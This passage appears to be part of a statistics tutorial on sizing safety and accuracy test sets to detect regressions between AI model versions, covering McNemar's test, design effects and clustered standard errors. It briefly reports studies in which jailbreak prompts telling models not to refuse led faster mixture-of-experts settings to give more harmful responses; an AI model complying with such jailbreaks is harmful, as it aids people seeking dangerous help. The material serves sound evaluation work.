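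A course handout by Newsom (2026) uses the program G*Power to find the sample size for a medium effect (w = 0.3) with one degree of freedom, and gets 88. The formula gives 7.85/0.09 = 87.2, which rounds up to the same number. But if an evaluator split 88 responses between the two versions, a two-sided test would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, not much above its 5% false-alarm rate. Calculating w from the two failure rates is safer than choosing a label such as "medium".

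### Why the theory assumes a shrinking effect

Counts are not normal variables, so the noncentral chi-squared only approximates the distribution of X². The approximation relies on a limit as the number of items n grows, but this limit isn't useful if the effect stays fixed. If Δ stays at 2 points while n increases, λ grows in proportion to n and the power goes to 1. Notes from Purdue University make the same point about comparing tests. At a fixed effect, every reasonable test has power near 1 in large samples, so the limit can't distinguish between them.

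We let the effect shrink as the sample grows, at the rate that keeps the power between α and 1. Statisticians call such effects local alternatives. Setting Δ = c/√n for some constant c cancels the n in the formula for λ, leaving λ = c²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)). X² then converges to a noncentral chi-squared distribution with that λ.

Zhang (2024), in *On the asymptotic distributions of some test statistics for two-way contingency tables*, credits William Cochran with suggesting this approach for Pearson's test in 1952. Mitra (1958), in *On the limiting power function of the frequency chi-square test*, and Meng and Chapman (1966) independently supplied the proofs. Wellner (2008), in *Local Power Approximations*, compares two ways of setting up the limit for a single set of counts. The first holds the null hypothesis fixed, moves the alternative towards it, and divides the squared shifts by the null probabilities.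 The second holds the alternative fixed, moves the null towards it, and divides by the alternative probabilities. The difference between the two vanishes in the limit but not in a real sample.

A model's regression doesn't get smaller as items are added to the test. The evaluator has one Δ and one n, sets c = Δ√n, and relies on the limiting distribution being a close enough approximation at that n.

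The accuracy of the noncentral chi-squared approximation depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to chance variation. Zhang shows that if the effect stays fixed, the statistic, suitably centred and scaled, tends to a normal distribution whose variance depends on both the failure rates and the strength of the effect. In the running example, the corresponding calculation gives z a standard deviation of about 0.96 instead of 1. That would raise the power with 1,142 items from 80% to about 81%, a negligible difference in practice.

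Zhang is much more pessimistic about the approximation, reporting that it often fails even under local alternatives. In simulations with a six-by-six table, the distribution of the statistic was still far from its supposed limit with 5,000 observations, whereas 200 were enough for a four-by-four table. The six-by-six result seems less worrying for planning than it sounds, because the simulation uses an effect of c = ±1 and a null probability of 1/36 in every cell, which makes λ equal to 36 × 36, or 1,296. A test with that λ has power close to 1. Sample-size calculations use λ of around 6 to 13, and the simulation doesn't test the approximation in that range.

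*Asymptotics for generalized chi-square goodness-of-fit tests* (Drost, 1988) is more relevant because it includes effects of ordinary size. Drost calculates exact power for tests that compare a single sample with fixed probabilities, mostly with 20 or 50 observations in four to ten categories. For Pearson's test, the noncentral chi-squared approximation was often wrong by more than four percentage points, even with 100 observations. Drost calls this tolerable but not quite satisfactory, whereas Patnaik considered the approximation adequate for practical purposes. Drost also proves that the bound on the error grows as the alternative moves away from the null and shrinks as the sample grows. With 900 items per version, Patnaik's view is probably the better guide, although the number of failures matters more than the number of items, and very low counts cause separate problems.

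### Pearson, Wald and likelihood-ratio tests

The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests also apply to this table. The Wald test uses a standard error based on the two versions' separate failure rates, which is the source of V in the first section's formula. The likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the data under two separate failure rates with their probability under one shared rate, and its statistic is twice the logarithm of that ratio. For 10 and 20 failures out of 500 each, Pearson's statistic is 3.44, the squared Wald statistic is 3.45 and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 3.50.

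All three statistics have the same noncentral chi-squared limit under local alternatives, meaning effects that shrink like 1/√n. If the versions are equally safe, the differences between the statistics vanish as n grows. Contiguity, a property described in a University of Maryland handout, means that whatever vanishes under the null hypothesis also vanishes under local alternatives, so the differences do too. The three tests therefore have the same limiting power.

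In a finite sample, each test has its own λ. For the Wald test it is nΔ²/V. For the likelihood-ratio test, SAS's *The POWER Procedure* obtains it by putting the true failure rates into the test statistic. Drost found that this kind of λ predicts the power of a likelihood-ratio test better than Pearson's λ does. For Pearson's test, SAS works with z, using the pooled variance to set the critical value and the unpooled variance to describe how the observed difference varies when there is a regression.

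The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power in the running example, rounded to the nearest whole number. The last column applies when the evaluator already has the old version's results on 5,000 other items from the same pool and only needs to run the new version.

| Method | Per version, two-sided | Per version, one-sided | New version only, one-sided, with 5,000 old results |
|---|---|---|---|
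| Pearson, from λ | 1,142 | 900 | 344 |
| Pearson, with SAS's two variances | 1,141 | 899 | 437 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,121 | 883 | 433 |
| Wald | 1,138 | 896 | 632 |

With equal numbers of items, the choice of method hardly matters because the Pearson and Wald tests are nearly the same. The reciprocal of the squared Wald statistic is always 1/X² − 1/(2n), so the tests can disagree only when X² is very close to the critical value. Their calculated power can differ even when their exact power is the same. In the coffee example, the Toronto slides use the Wald λ of 4.17, which gives 53% power, while Pearson's λ of 4.00 gives 52%. With 100 consumers, however, both tests reject the null hypothesis at the same counts, 60 or more and 40 or fewer, so both have an exact power of 54%.

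The methods do give different answers when the two versions have very unequal numbers of items. The 5,000 old results pull the pooled failure rate down towards 2%, so the pooled variance understates how much the new version's results vary at a true rate of 4%. The formula for λ assumes that z has a standard deviation of 1, which is no longer close to true, and Pearson's test would have a power of only about 74% with the 344 items calculated from it. The Wald test does need more items than Pearson's test, because its standard error rises when the new version fails often, which makes a regression harder to declare.

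Reusing old results cuts the number of new items needed from 900 to about 440. An evaluator who does so should use the formula with two variances and avoid the Wald test.

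## Testing both versions on the same items

Most evaluators keep one list of items and give it to every version, so they can compare two versions item by item. Suppose that the old version again fails 10 of 500 items and the new version 20, but that both now answer the same 500 items. At the rates in the running example, the results overlap like this:

| | New version unsafe | New version safe | Total |
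|---|---|---|---|
| Old version unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Old version safe | 15 | 475 | 490 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Both versions fail the same 5 items. The new version also fails 15 others, and the old version fails 5 others. Subtracting the old version's total from the new version's cancels the shared failures and leaves 15 − 5 = 10. The 475 items that both versions pass don't affect this difference. Only the 20 flips are evidence of which version is worse, although the other items still matter for estimating how often each version fails.

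### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of items that flip from safe to unsafe and c the number that flip from unsafe to safe. If the versions are equally safe, each flip is like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. In b + c tosses, b has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The square of this is the statistic that Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

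X² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the two versions are equally safe, X² has approximately the same distribution as Pearson's statistic. Here X² is 10²/20 = 5.0, compared with 3.44 from Pearson's test on the same totals from separate samples.

The evaluator can also skip the bell curve and use the coin tosses directly. The probability of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, which is the p-value of the exact one-sided test. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.)

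Either form of the test needs item-by-item results. If failures rise from 10 to 20, 10 items may have flipped to unsafe and none to safe, which gives X² = 10, or 20 may have flipped to unsafe and 10 to safe, which gives X² = 3.3. Outsiders can't run the test if a developer publishes only the two failure rates.

### The number of shared items

As with Pearson's test, we get the noncentrality parameter by putting expected values into the statistic. With n shared items and a flip rate f, we expect b − c to be nΔ and b + c to be nf, so

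λ = (nΔ)²/(nf) = nΔ²/f

In the running example, f is 0.04, so each shared item adds 0.0004/0.04, or 0.01, to λ. A one-sided test with 80% power needs λ = 6.18, which takes about 620 items. Separate samples took about 900 items per version, so sharing the items cuts total responses from about 1,800 to 1,240.

The saving comes from items that both versions fail. If the two results on each item were independent, the flip rate would be

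0.02 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.0584

so 5.8% of items would flip. The required number would then be 6.18 × 0.0584/0.0004, or about 900, and the advantage would be gone. The versions would share only 0.08% of items as failures, instead of 1%.

Pairing often reduces the number of items needed by more on accuracy benchmarks. Kotawala found that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. This ratio is roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. In the running example, ρ is about 0.33, so the ratio is about 1.5.

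Kotawala warns that multiplying a calculator's answer for separate samples by 1 − ρ gives half the required number of items if that answer includes only one model's variance. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the mistake gives 515 items instead of 1,028. An evaluator can catch it by checking the calculator's answer against the formula for separate samples, which gives about 1,470 items per model in this case.

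### The same data as differences

McNemar's test is close to the t test on score differences. If unsafe responses score 1 and safe ones score 0, the difference is 1 for an item that changes from safe to unsafe, −1 for one that changes from unsafe to safe, and 0 for the rest.

The mean of these differences is Δ. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the mean square is f and the variance is

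σ² = f − Δ² = 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0396

With this σ, the noncentral t gives 614 items, compared with 619 from λ before rounding. The results differ slightly because McNemar's test uses f, the variance the differences would have if Δ were zero.

### Why Δ alone does not fix the number

The number of items needed to detect a rise of 2 points depends on the flip rate, which is also in the formula. The table keeps Δ at 2 points and changes only the flip rate.

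| Flip rate | Share of flips that go to unsafe | Items for 80% power, one-sided | Power with 620 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 460 | 89% |
| 4% | 75% | 620 | 80% |
| 5.8% | 67% | 900 | 66% |
| 8% | 62% | 1,240 | 55% |
| 12.5% | 58% | 1,930 | 41% |

For a fixed Δ, more flips mean less power, even though flips are the only informative items. The extra flips must go equally in both directions, so they cancel on average but add noise to b − c. If the share of flips that go from safe to unsafe were fixed instead, a higher flip rate would raise power.

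If one version fails 2% of items and the other fails 4%, the flip rate can't be above 6%. The last two rows apply when failures are more common, for example when the items include strong jailbreaks.

The minimum detectable regression therefore depends on which two versions are compared as well as on the test set. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about videos. A 3.0-point gain from one technique was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first pair of systems disagreed less often.

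You can also plan by counting flips. In the running example, bad flips outnumber good ones 3 to 1, and 620 items produce about 25 flips. *Qistas*, the fairness protocol, calculated that an exact two-sided test needs about 30 flips to detect a 3-to-1 split. Its refusal test had only 30 pairs of prompts at first and was expanded to 50 because of this analysis. Even with 50 pairs, 60% would have to flip to reach 30.

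G*Power can calculate exact power for McNemar's test, but as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains, the user has to enter the flip rate, which is the proportion of pairs that disagree. The best guess probably comes from earlier pairs of versions tested on the same items.

Without such data, the two failure rates still limit the share of items that can flip. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower limit of Δ, where every flip goes the same way, and an upper limit equal to the rate expected if the two versions failed independently. In the running example, these limits are 2% and 5.8%, which require about 310 and 900 items. The upper limit assumes that one version's failure on an item doesn't make the other less likely to fail it, which seems safe for two versions of one model.

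Stark and colleagues also propose a way to correct a bad guess partway through. The evaluator starts with the smallest number of items, counts the flips without looking at their direction, and recalculates how many items are needed. Because the evaluator doesn't learn which version is doing worse, this doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. In their example, a comparison of two kinds of scan for pancreatic cancer, re-estimating the flip rate and the prevalence of the disease raised the sample from 133 patients to 200. The method is less precise when failures are rare. The first 310 items in the running example would contain about 12 flips, which is compatible with a flip rate from about 2% to 7%.

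### Exact, mid-p and approximate tests

The exact test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. The actual rate is usually lower, because the number of flips is a whole number and the test can rarely hit 5% exactly. If 25 items flip, 17 to unsafe and 8 to safe, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.054, just above the 5% threshold. The approximate test gives z = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.036, which is below the threshold.

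The mid-p test is a compromise that subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value, which gives 0.038 here.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The exact test's actual rate was often half that or less. The approximate test exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a worst rate of 5.37%, and the mid-p test never exceeded it. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the approximate test needed 42 pairs on average, the mid-p test 43 and the exact test 49. They advise against ever using the exact test. They also reject the "continuity-corrected" version found in many textbooks, which behaves much like the exact test.

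The running example shows the same pattern at a more realistic size. With 620 items and a flip rate of 4%, the exact one-sided test has a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and a power of 77%. The mid-p and approximate tests both have a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and a power of 82%. The exact test needs about 670 items to reach 80% power.

For a safety test with a few dozen flips, mid-p seems the better default because the exact test's guarantee on false alarms makes it miss more regressions. Someone who has promised in advance that the false alarm rate won't exceed 5% might still prefer the exact test. The choice matters less as the number of flips grows, but it can still matter in borderline cases. Kotawala reports a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one.

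### Detecting small drops in accuracy

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) applied the exact one-sided test to a problem much like detecting a safety regression. Companies often alter a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and want to know whether its answers have got worse. The researchers tested altered versions of two Llama 3 chat models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama without chat training. They used 25,282 items from six accuracy benchmarks, except for the 70-billion-parameter model, which they tested on five of the benchmarks, with 20,282 items.

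They began with four changes that should not affect the smaller chat model's answers: running the same command twice, switching the software, using one processor instead of eight, and moving to different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flipped, even with random word choice switched off. In the plain rerun, 163 items flipped from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. Nearly all of these were in a mathematics benchmark where the model writes out its solutions. The test flagged none of the four changes.

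It did flag several real alterations. When the smaller chat model used 8-bit numbers for attention and for its stored record of the text so far, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with 1,241 flips to wrong and 1,042 to right (p = 0.00002). A different 8-bit version had almost as many flips, but 1,095 were to wrong and 1,106 to right, so accuracy didn't fall. Kübler and colleagues use this contrast to argue against an earlier proposal by Dutta and colleagues to treat a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of degradation, which would have flagged both versions.

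The smallest drop reported as significant was 0.29 points, in the 70-billion-parameter model, where 453 answers flipped from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which pairs the answers by item, gives a z of 2.0, whereas treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would give a z of about 0.6.

The evidence for the 0.29-point drop is weaker than for the 0.79-point drop. Its p-value was 0.025, and the study tested 13 altered models, so one p-value this low could easily arise by chance. The study also had only about 64% power to detect a true drop of 0.29 points, and its minimum detectable drop was about 0.36 points, so a similar study could well miss another drop that small.

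These results are for accuracy, but the same test works for safety because it needs only a pass or fail on each item. The estimates will be less precise on most safety test sets, which have a few hundred items rather than more than 20,000. Flip rates may also differ. These models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, which leaves plenty of borderline items, while a model that fails 2% of safety items may have few.

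### Removing items that never flip

If items without flips give no information about direction, the evaluator may want to drop them. This reduces n and raises both Δ and f in proportion, so λ stays the same. However, it is hard to know in advance which items won't flip.

Kübler and colleagues looked for them among the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. They ran the original 8-billion-parameter chat model ten times with a little random word choice and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. They then removed these questions and repeated two of the comparisons. The test set shrank by almost half but kept 89% of the flips for one altered model and 86% for the other. (They report 6,807 remaining questions, although 12,032 minus 5,604 is 6,428.)

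Trimming looks useful for a developer who tests many small alterations of one model, but it is riskier for safety tests of a new version. It would remove most of the items that the old version reliably passes, and a retrained model might start to fail those items. Even in this study, where the alterations were mild, more than a tenth of the flips were on questions that the trimming removed. The share would probably be larger for a new version, because it has been trained differently. The failure rate on a trimmed set is also a poor guide to the failure rate on the original one.

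### A safety regression, and the noise in reruns

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested refusals in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts, but they usually check only that accuracy holds. Nine models received 472 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and an automated grader labelled the responses. Exact two-sided McNemar tests then compared the normal and faster settings.

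With about two-thirds of the usual experts and a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the share of harmful responses rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than 2 points. In Qwen, 101 responses became harmful, so 14 must have become safe to give that net change. Human annotators who counted only clearly harmful responses found a rise of 13.6 points in Qwen and 2.5 points in DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek rise was not significant. Using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response removed nearly all of the rise that the automated grader had measured.

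McNemar's test can also miss a real change in behaviour. When Qwen received the harmful requests without a jailbreak, the faster setting changed 28 labels, compared with 9 in a rerun of the unchanged model. Equal numbers flipped in each direction, so the failure rate stayed the same and the test could not detect that the model was now answering a different set of harmful requests. An evaluator who thinks some failures are much worse than others should read the flipped items as well as count them.

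To measure the noise, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran seven of the unchanged models four more times, with the requests in a different order each time. With three ways of presenting the requests, this gave 84 comparisons in which the model had not changed. Up to 12.5% of the labels flipped, and the largest net change was 2.75 points. Four of the 84 tests had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as the 4.2 expected by chance, so noise did not noticeably raise the false positive rate.

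A net change of 2.75 points is larger than the regression in the running example, so a raw change of that size on 472 items may not reflect a real difference. With 472 items, the smallest regression that a one-sided test can detect is about 2.3 points if 4% of items flip and 4.0 points if 12.5% do.

Reruns also protect against an unlucky baseline. In all four reruns of another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the rate of harmful responses was 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than in the first run, and one of these differences had a p-value of 0.0005. The first run had happened to come out high, so any new version compared with it alone would have looked safer than it was. The researchers therefore compared the faster settings with every run of the original model. Qwen's rise was between 17.4 and 19.1 points whichever run served as the baseline.

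## Grouped items and repeated answers

The figure of 620 shared items is valid only if the results on different items are independent, which is rarely true of safety test sets. Developers often write a few dozen templates, such as a role-play in which the model must stay in character, and insert different harmful requests into each. If a new version is more likely to go along with one role-play, several items built on it will probably flip together. Ten such flips are weaker evidence of a general regression than ten flips on unrelated items.

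Paraphrases, translations and repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur gives the extreme case of an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, and so has run only one trial.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has G templates with m items each, so n = Gm. For each item, let D be the difference between the two versions' scores, and let σ² be the variance of D. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences on two items from the same template, and assume that different templates are independent.

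The sum of the m differences in one template contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up G templates and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average difference:

Var(D̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without grouping, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the **design effect**, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for a model's repeated attempts at one problem and confirms it by simulation.

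With 10 items per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The running example then needs about 1,175 items (118 templates) instead of 620. If ρ is 0.3, it needs about 2,290 items.

An evaluator who ignores the grouping also gets more false alarms. Suppose some templates got worse and others got better, with no change on average. With a design effect of 1.9, an evaluator who treats the items as independent would report a regression about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

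### The correlation of the differences

In a paired test, ρ is the correlation among the differences between the two versions' results, and it can be much lower than the correlation among one version's results. A template that often makes both versions fail causes each version's failures to cluster, but subtracting one version's result from the other's removes this shared effect.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so for comparing one kind of prompt with another, the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study did not apply this correction when comparing models, because all four had answered the same prompts. That made the comparison more precise,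 and the correction would have made it look less precise.

However, using the same prompts for both versions removes only the difficulty that they share. If the gap between the versions varies from template to template, the differences within a template are still correlated. This seems likely in safety testing, because retraining can fix one jailbreak and introduce another. In the worst case, all items from a template change result together, ρ is 1, and ten variants provide no more information than one.

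The best source for ρ is probably an earlier pair of versions tested on the same templates. A small pilot isn't enough, since 120 items would contain only about five flips in the running example.

### Clustered standard errors

Once the results are in, the evaluator can allow for grouping without estimating ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For each template, subtract D̄ from every difference and add up the results to get a total R. Then

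SE = √(sum of R² over all templates) / n

If the differences within a template are unrelated, they partly cancel in R, and the standard error is close to the usual one. If they are positively correlated, they cancel less, so both R and the standard error are larger.

Suppose the 500 items in the earlier example, of which 15 flipped to unsafe and 5 to safe, came from 50 templates of ten items each. If every flip is in a different template, dividing D̄ by its clustered standard error gives 2.36, above the critical value of 1.68. If the 15 flips to unsafe are instead in just two templates, ten in one and five in the other, while the flips to safe are still spread out, the ratio falls to 0.88. McNemar's test gives 2.24 in both cases because it doesn't account for templates.

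The concentrated case is weak evidence that the new version is worse in general. But the new version fails every variant of a template that the old one passed, which may well be a reason to delay a release. An evaluator should run the overall test and also list the flips by template.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. The design effect in the table is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

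| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |

On DROP, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain the true score only about 48% of the time. These 2024 figures are for single models' scores, so they are a poor guide to ρ for the difference between two current versions. They do show that the number of questions can be misleading, since DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

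*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends clustered errors to measures that aren't simple averages, such as the F1 score often used for classifiers, and gives sample-size formulas based on pilot data. The method allows any pattern of correlation within groups but relies on having many independent groups.

The exact and mid-p versions of McNemar's test have no such correction, and dividing the flip counts by the design effect doesn't provide one. As Kaur notes, the effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance and is usually not a whole number. An alternative is the sign-reversal test that *Qistas* uses, modified to reverse the signs of all the differences in a template together.

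### The ceiling on power with a fixed set of templates

Extra variants of an existing template are easy to write, especially with a language model's help, but each one adds less information than the last. The effective sample size is Gm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which approaches G/ρ as m grows. With 40 templates and ρ = 0.1, it never exceeds 400.

In the running example, the noncentrality parameter is then at most

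δ = √400 × 0.02/√0.04 = 2

A one-sided test with 80% power needs a δ of 2.49.

| Items per template | Total items (40 templates) | Effective sample size | δ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 143 | 1.20 | 33% |
| 10 | 400 | 211 | 1.45 | 42% |
| 25 | 1,000 | 294 | 1.71 | 53% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 367 | 1.92 | 61% |
| No limit | No limit | 400 | 2.00 | 64% |

Going from 1,000 items to 4,000 adds only eight percentage points of power. To reach 80% power, the evaluator needs more than 62 templates (620 × 0.1). With 80 templates, 31 items each are enough, or 2,480 in total. With 118 templates, ten items each are enough, which lowers the total to 1,180.

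Medical researchers meet the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.005 within teams, 22 women per team would be enough. With a correlation of 0.07, the trial would need at least 385 × 0.07, or 27, teams per arm, so 20 would be too few however many women each team enrolled. Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage lowering the assumed correlation to make such a design look feasible.

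The ceiling applies to conclusions about templates in general. If an evaluator cares only about these 40, perhaps because they are the jailbreaks people actually use, the variation between templates is no longer sampling error, and additional variants keep adding power. But the result would provide little evidence about new jailbreaks.

### Few groups and unequal groups

With grouped items, the t distribution matters again even if there are thousands of items. The simplest analysis averages the differences within each template and runs a t test on the averages. With G templates, the test has G − 1 degrees of freedom, however many items each template has.

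| Groups | Degrees of freedom | Critical value, one-sided 5% | Critical value, two-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 1.796 | 2.201 |
| 40 | 39 | 1.685 | 2.023 |
| Very many | – | 1.645 | 1.960 |

With 40 templates the correction is slight, lowering the 64% ceiling to about 63%. With 12 templates, it raises the δ needed for 80% power from 2.49 to 2.66, and near the ceiling that small increase can require many more items. For example, with 12 templates and ρ = 0.01, the bell-curve formula gives 106 items per template and the noncentral t gives 142. With ρ = 0.1, 12 templates can't exceed about 27% power in the running example.

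Using the normal distribution can also make an infeasible design look feasible. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that, with five groups per arm and an effect of half a standard deviation, 80% power is impossible if ρ is above 0.079. That limit is based on the normal distribution. With the noncentral t distribution and eight degrees of freedom, it falls to about 0.061.

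Miller's clustered standard error needs the same care when there are few groups. With 12 equal groups, dividing the estimated difference by this standard error and using 1.645 as the critical value gives a false-alarm rate of about 7%, because the formula slightly underestimates the variance and 1.645 is too low for so few groups.

Unequal group sizes raise the design effect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the formula

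design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

where m̄ is the average group size and CV is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. Suppose half the templates have 2 items and half have 18. The average is still 10, but CV is 0.8 and the design effect is 2.54 instead of 1.9. The running example then needs about 1,570 items. For 40 templates with this CV, the ceiling on the effective sample size drops from 400 to 244.

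*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calls the average group size a reasonable approximation when sizes differ, but using it here would leave the test about 400 items short. The evaluator can recover some of the lost precision by giving items in large templates less weight, which lowers the design effect to about 2.4, but it is better to write the same number of variants for each template from the start.

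### Several answers to each item

An evaluator can also collect several answers to each item, which reduces answer luck but not item luck. Miller's analysis shows by how much. Let x be the model's average score on an item over many answers. It varies between items with variance Var(x), which reflects their difficulty. Single answers vary around x, with an average variance of E[σ_i²]. With K answers per item, the variance of the mean score over n items is

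(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K) / n

More answers per item reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the items' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

This is the design effect again, with the answers to one item as the group. The correlation between answers to the same item is Var(x) divided by the total variance, which is 1/3 here, so unlimited answers to n items give at most as much precision as one answer each to 3n separate items.

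For two versions that answer the same items, the per-item variance becomes

ω² + σ_old²/K_old + σ_new²/K_new

where ω² is the variance between items in the true difference between the versions, and the other terms come from randomness in each version's answers. In an example with 198 questions, a two-sided test and 80% power, Miller finds that raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. This example contains the same slip as Miller's 969-question example: both set ω² at 1/9 when it should be 1/12. With 1/12, the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

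The split is easy to estimate for pass/fail results. An item that fails with probability x flips between two runs of the same version with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice its answer variance. Half of a version's rerun flip rate therefore estimates its answer variance. Suppose 2% of items flip when either version is rerun, a rate within the range earlier sections reported for unchanged models. Each version's answer variance is then 0.01. The two add up to 0.02, half of the 0.04 in the running example, which leaves 0.02 for ω².

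| Answers per item from each version | Items for 80% power | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 460 | 1,850 |
| 5 | 370 | 3,710 |
| 10 | 340 | 6,800 |

Repeated answers reduce the number of items needed but increase the number of responses to generate and grade. They make sense when items are scarce, for instance because experts write them by hand. An evaluator with plenty of independent items is better off adding new items than collecting repeated answers.

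Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, just to reduce variance. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero makes every item a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score, which is a worse problem for safety because an item with a 2% chance of an unsafe answer would probably get a safe answer every time.

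Reports should also state whether a count refers to items or answers. Kaur describes the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that ever produced such a response (a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of such responses among all answers, which is closer to what users would experience.

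### A power calculation that counted the wrong unit

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, the code-review study whose pilot called for 55 pairs per model, compared two ways of giving an AI model a reviewer's requested changes. Seven models each attempted 36 programming tasks 13 times under each method, which produced 468 pairs per model. Those pairs are easy to mistake for a large sample, but they come from repeated runs of the same 36 tasks.

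The pilot calculation treated the pairs as independent, but the 13 pairs from one task were often nearly duplicates. The design effect, 1 + 12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same task, ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 45 independent pairs. The revised paper says that the planned power doesn't apply to its final analysis, and that the number of tasks wasn't based on any calculation.

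The highest correlation, 0.95, was for the correctness of the model qwen3-coder. The new method made no difference to its success on short files but raised it by 23 to 83 points on longer ones, so the size of the gain depended almost entirely on the task. The pilot calculation had recommended two runs per task, or 72 pairs, which would have been equivalent to about 37 independent pairs. The 468 pairs were equivalent to about 38. For the correctness of llama3.1, where the correlation was 0.11, the additional runs roughly tripled the effective sample size, from 65 to 200.

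The revised analysis averages the runs for each task and compares the 36 averages. For correctness, the minimum detectable effects range from 3 to 21 percentage points, based on a t distribution with 35 degrees of freedom. The tasks are not fully independent either, because a program generated most of them from shared parts and only 26 of the 129 review comments have distinct wording. The paper therefore limits its conclusions to tasks that the same templates could produce. Most template-based safety tests should probably do the same.

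### Mixed models and Bayesian models

A clustered standard error corrects the uncertainty without modelling its sources. A mixed model includes a fixed effect for the difference between the versions and random effects for templates and items, and it estimates the variance of each random effect separately. For pass/fail results, the usual choice is a generalized linear mixed model, which models the log-odds of failure.

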